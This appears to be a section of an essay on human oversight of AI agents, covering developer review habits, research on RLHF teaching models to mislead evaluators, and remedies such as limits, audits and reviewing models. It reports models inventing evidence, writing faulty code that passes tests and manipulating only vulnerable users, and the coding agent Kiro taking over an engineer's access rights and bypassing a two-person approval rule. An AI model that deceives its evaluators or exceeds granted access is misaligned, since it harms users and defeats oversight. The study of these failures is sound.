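If lack of expertise were the main obstacle to oversight, experienced programmers should supervise coding agents well. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents for work every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

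Many of the developers put a lot of effort into preparation, setting limits, drafting plans with the agent and dividing the work into small pieces. But they rarely watched an agent work, and they relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed the result.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Judge the plan instead of the work | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may not cover the mistake |
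| Skim the code and the agent's summary | A small error looks like everything around it |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer is least able to notice a mistake there |

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," they said. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more when the agents agreed, which is reasonable only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

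One developer, by contrast, read and approved every line because colleagues needed someone who knew exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much output to read.

The interviews show that people who can check an agent's work don't always do so. They are weaker evidence that supervising agents erodes skill, because the researchers spoke to each developer only once. One developer struggled to change a font size in code an agent had written, but the difficulty was that the code was unfamiliar, which could happen with a colleague's code too. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a person who said their coding skills were "getting rusty". This is closer to Bainbridge's point, but it is one person's impression.

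Owners would therefore probably not read a fuller record. Relying on tests is more promising. One developer suggested that, with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. An owner could similarly decide beforehand what a good result must include, without following how the agent found it. For home insurance, that might be cover for burst pipes and no gap between the old policy and the new one.

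### Does training for approval make mistakes more convincing?

The feedback loop depends on training that makes an agent better at winning approval without making it better at the task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training has this effect, using two small language models that are now several generations old. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well with the reward model.

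In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long story was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training the models raised the share of output that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved its accuracy. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, the share of wrong ones accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually tried.

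In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code behind the story experiment. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it.

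They repeated one of the two story setups with the full text, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%, and the sign of misleading behavior disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human judges. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut off about a third of the problems. The original result is therefore poor evidence about developers who train models carefully.

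Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because people who judge an AI's work often can't check it fully. This argument has some force for personal agents, since an owner who approves an insurance switch without reading the policies is much like a judge who hasn't seen the story. If a developer trained its agent on such approvals, the agent could learn to recommend insurance that sounds good more easily than insurance that is good.

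Feedback from users may carry a greater risk than ratings from paid reviewers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check of typical conversations could easily miss the problem. The critics of the 2024 experiment, who include Carroll, accept that training on user feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in released products.

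Developers may be able to reduce the effect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that labels training examples by how strict their evaluator was, then asks the model to behave as if a strict evaluator were judging it. On average, the model's rate of wrongly agreeing fell from 47.9% to 21.6%. But three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement, so a developer would have to test each model.

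Until such methods are reliable, a developer should treat an owner's approval as a sign that the owner liked the result, and should seek separate evidence that it was correct.

### Redesigning human review

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of human supervisors as seriously as the abilities of agents. They list about two dozen remedies, from prompts that make people think to scheduled breaks, and recommend using several together. They do not test the combination in their paper, but research on people and software is relevant to some of the individual remedies.

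| Remedy | Evidence so far | Use in a household |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides before seeing the AI's suggestion | Less overreliance on AI advice, but users may dislike it | Practical for a few large decisions |
| Limits on what the agent may do without asking | People who wrote rules in Yan's experiment still approved most of the overreach they were asked about | Practical |
| Clearer displays of the agent's work | Magentic-UI's redesign raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy | Practical |
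| Planted errors that test attention | Studies of warnings used changed messages to measure inattention, which is not the same as curing it | Practical with harmless tests |
| Breaks, rotation and separate reviewers | Not tested with household agents | Rarely practical |

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the first remedy in 2021, calling it "cognitive forcing". In the insurance case, the owner would write down what she most needs covered before the agent shows her its choice. This takes a few minutes and gives her something to compare the choice with.

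Another option is to show the case against a result. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The AI in the experiment was right half the time, so accepting answers at random would produce a false trust rate of about 50%. Explanations that covered an answer's merits and faults lowered the rate to 40.9%, the lowest of any condition, but people still accepted many wrong answers. One-sided explanations in the answer's favor led to a much higher rate. An owner would still learn more from "Saves $200, but excludes water that backs up through drains" than from a list of the policy's advantages.

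Monitoring the supervisor is harder. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on faulty programs when they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. But they must have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so noticing an error may lead to a longer review rather than result from one. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate the two groups. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could misuse such monitoring, and owners might object to it at home.

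The workplace remedies show how poorly the proposal fits a household. A company can rotate reviewers and make sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it, but the owner of a household agent is usually the only reviewer, and she wants the task done.

People adapted to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that people may well adapt to agents too if they learn about their mistakes. The participants who caught more defects after seeing their earlier failures checked about as often as before but aimed their checks better, though practice may also have helped. However, an owner may not learn of a mistake such as a bad exclusion in an insurance policy for years.

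### Letting other models do most of the checking

A second approach has software do the routine checking and call the owner only when necessary. Meta's Sentinel and Anthropic's auto mode are early examples. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention rather than issuing commands. Since a person can examine only a few actions, the software has to choose well which ones to show the owner.

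Research teams offer some evidence for dividing the work this way. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. Between 8% and 18% of all corrections came from the person catching errors that others had made. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. The person hardly ever made the repair. This was a scientific setting, though, and an owner may not be able to tell whether an insurance policy, for example, is sensible.

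Bainbridge's irony is a serious objection to using models to review an agent's work. If the models settle every easy case, the owner will see only a few hard ones, and she will have to judge them with little practice and little memory of the task. Models can also share blind spots, and she would have no easy way to detect a mistake that both the agent and its reviewer had missed.

How much this matters depends on the questions the software sends her. She has never had the expertise to answer "Is this exclusion acceptable under standard underwriting practice?" But she can answer "Would you pay $90 more a year to cover flooding in the basement?" because she knows her basement and her budget, and using an agent won't change that. Reviewing models should therefore send her questions about what she wants. When the technical correctness of an action is in doubt, they should refer it to a specialist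 or leave the action undone.

This also limits the claim that better-trained agents will make human oversight obsolete. Even an agent that never made a technical mistake would need its owner to specify whether a $150 grocery limit included delivery.

### Limiting what agents may do

The most restrictive option is not to build some agents. In 2025, Mitchell and co-authors argued against developing fully autonomous agents. Not building them avoids relying on a supervisor who may be unable to supervise, but it also gives up whatever such agents could do for people who need a lot of help.

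Reducing autonomy doesn't remove every kind of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the system acted largely alone. Many of the incidents where a person took part in each step involved chatbots, such as ones that falsely claimed to be licensed therapists.

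In 60 incidents, people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the system was acting largely alone. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because the databases contain only incidents that became public. But the pattern makes sense, because an agent may finish an action before anyone can respond.

Some examples support limiting particular actions rather than relying on a general setting for an agent's autonomy. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent with permission to search but no means of payment could not have bought them.

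A limit also has to be one that the agent can't bypass with its own access. Amazon's coding agent Kiro took over an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve a change. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. At home, a bank account that needs both partners' approval for large transfers offers little protection if one agent can use both logins.

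### What an owner can still judge

An owner who can't evaluate the agent's reasoning can still check some of its effects. For the insurance switch, she could look at four things.

| What she checks | Evidence she can understand | What she still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | The insurer's confirmation that cover is active | Whether another policy was better |
| Spending | The premium and any cancellation fee on her statement | Whether a commission influenced the choice |
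| People contacted | A system record of who received her details | What they did with the details |
| Limits crossed | A notice that the agent tried something she had forbidden | Harm that she had not thought to forbid |

These checks work best when problems appear quickly. An owner might not discover the exclusion for water damage until a pipe bursts three years later. The checks also reveal little about harm to other people. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waitlist and then could not restore the person's place. The owner's booking might have looked normal.

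Providers can find problems that no single household would notice. Suppose an agent chooses a clearly unsuitable insurance policy for 5% of its users. An owner who switches once a year would probably see no sign of the problem, but a provider whose agent arranges a million switches would have 50,000 bad choices to detect. The provider could have insurance specialists check a sample of the agent's choices before releasing a new version, and keep checking after the release. It also controls which actions the agent can take and whether they can be reversed, so Wang and colleagues hold whoever configures the system partly responsible for failures.

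The provider may not look hard for a fault that earns it money. If the provider received a commission from one insurer, the agent might recommend that insurer slightly too often, with a plausible reason every time. One owner's complete record would contain only a single switch, but an independent auditor could detect the bias by comparing many recommendations. If the true error rate were 5% and the auditor checked a random sample of 500 switches, the auditor's estimate would usually fall within about two percentage points of the true rate.

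The law can require such audits and determine who pays when an agent's choice causes harm. The EU's AI Act already requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interpret, override and reverse what they do, but an agent that shops for household insurance may well fall outside that category. A right to one's own records, like the one in the AI AGENT Act, would help an owner prove that an agent ignored her instructions, but not that it favored a commercial partner, because evidence of favoritism is spread across thousands of other people's records. An auditor would need access to those records, with names and other private details removed.
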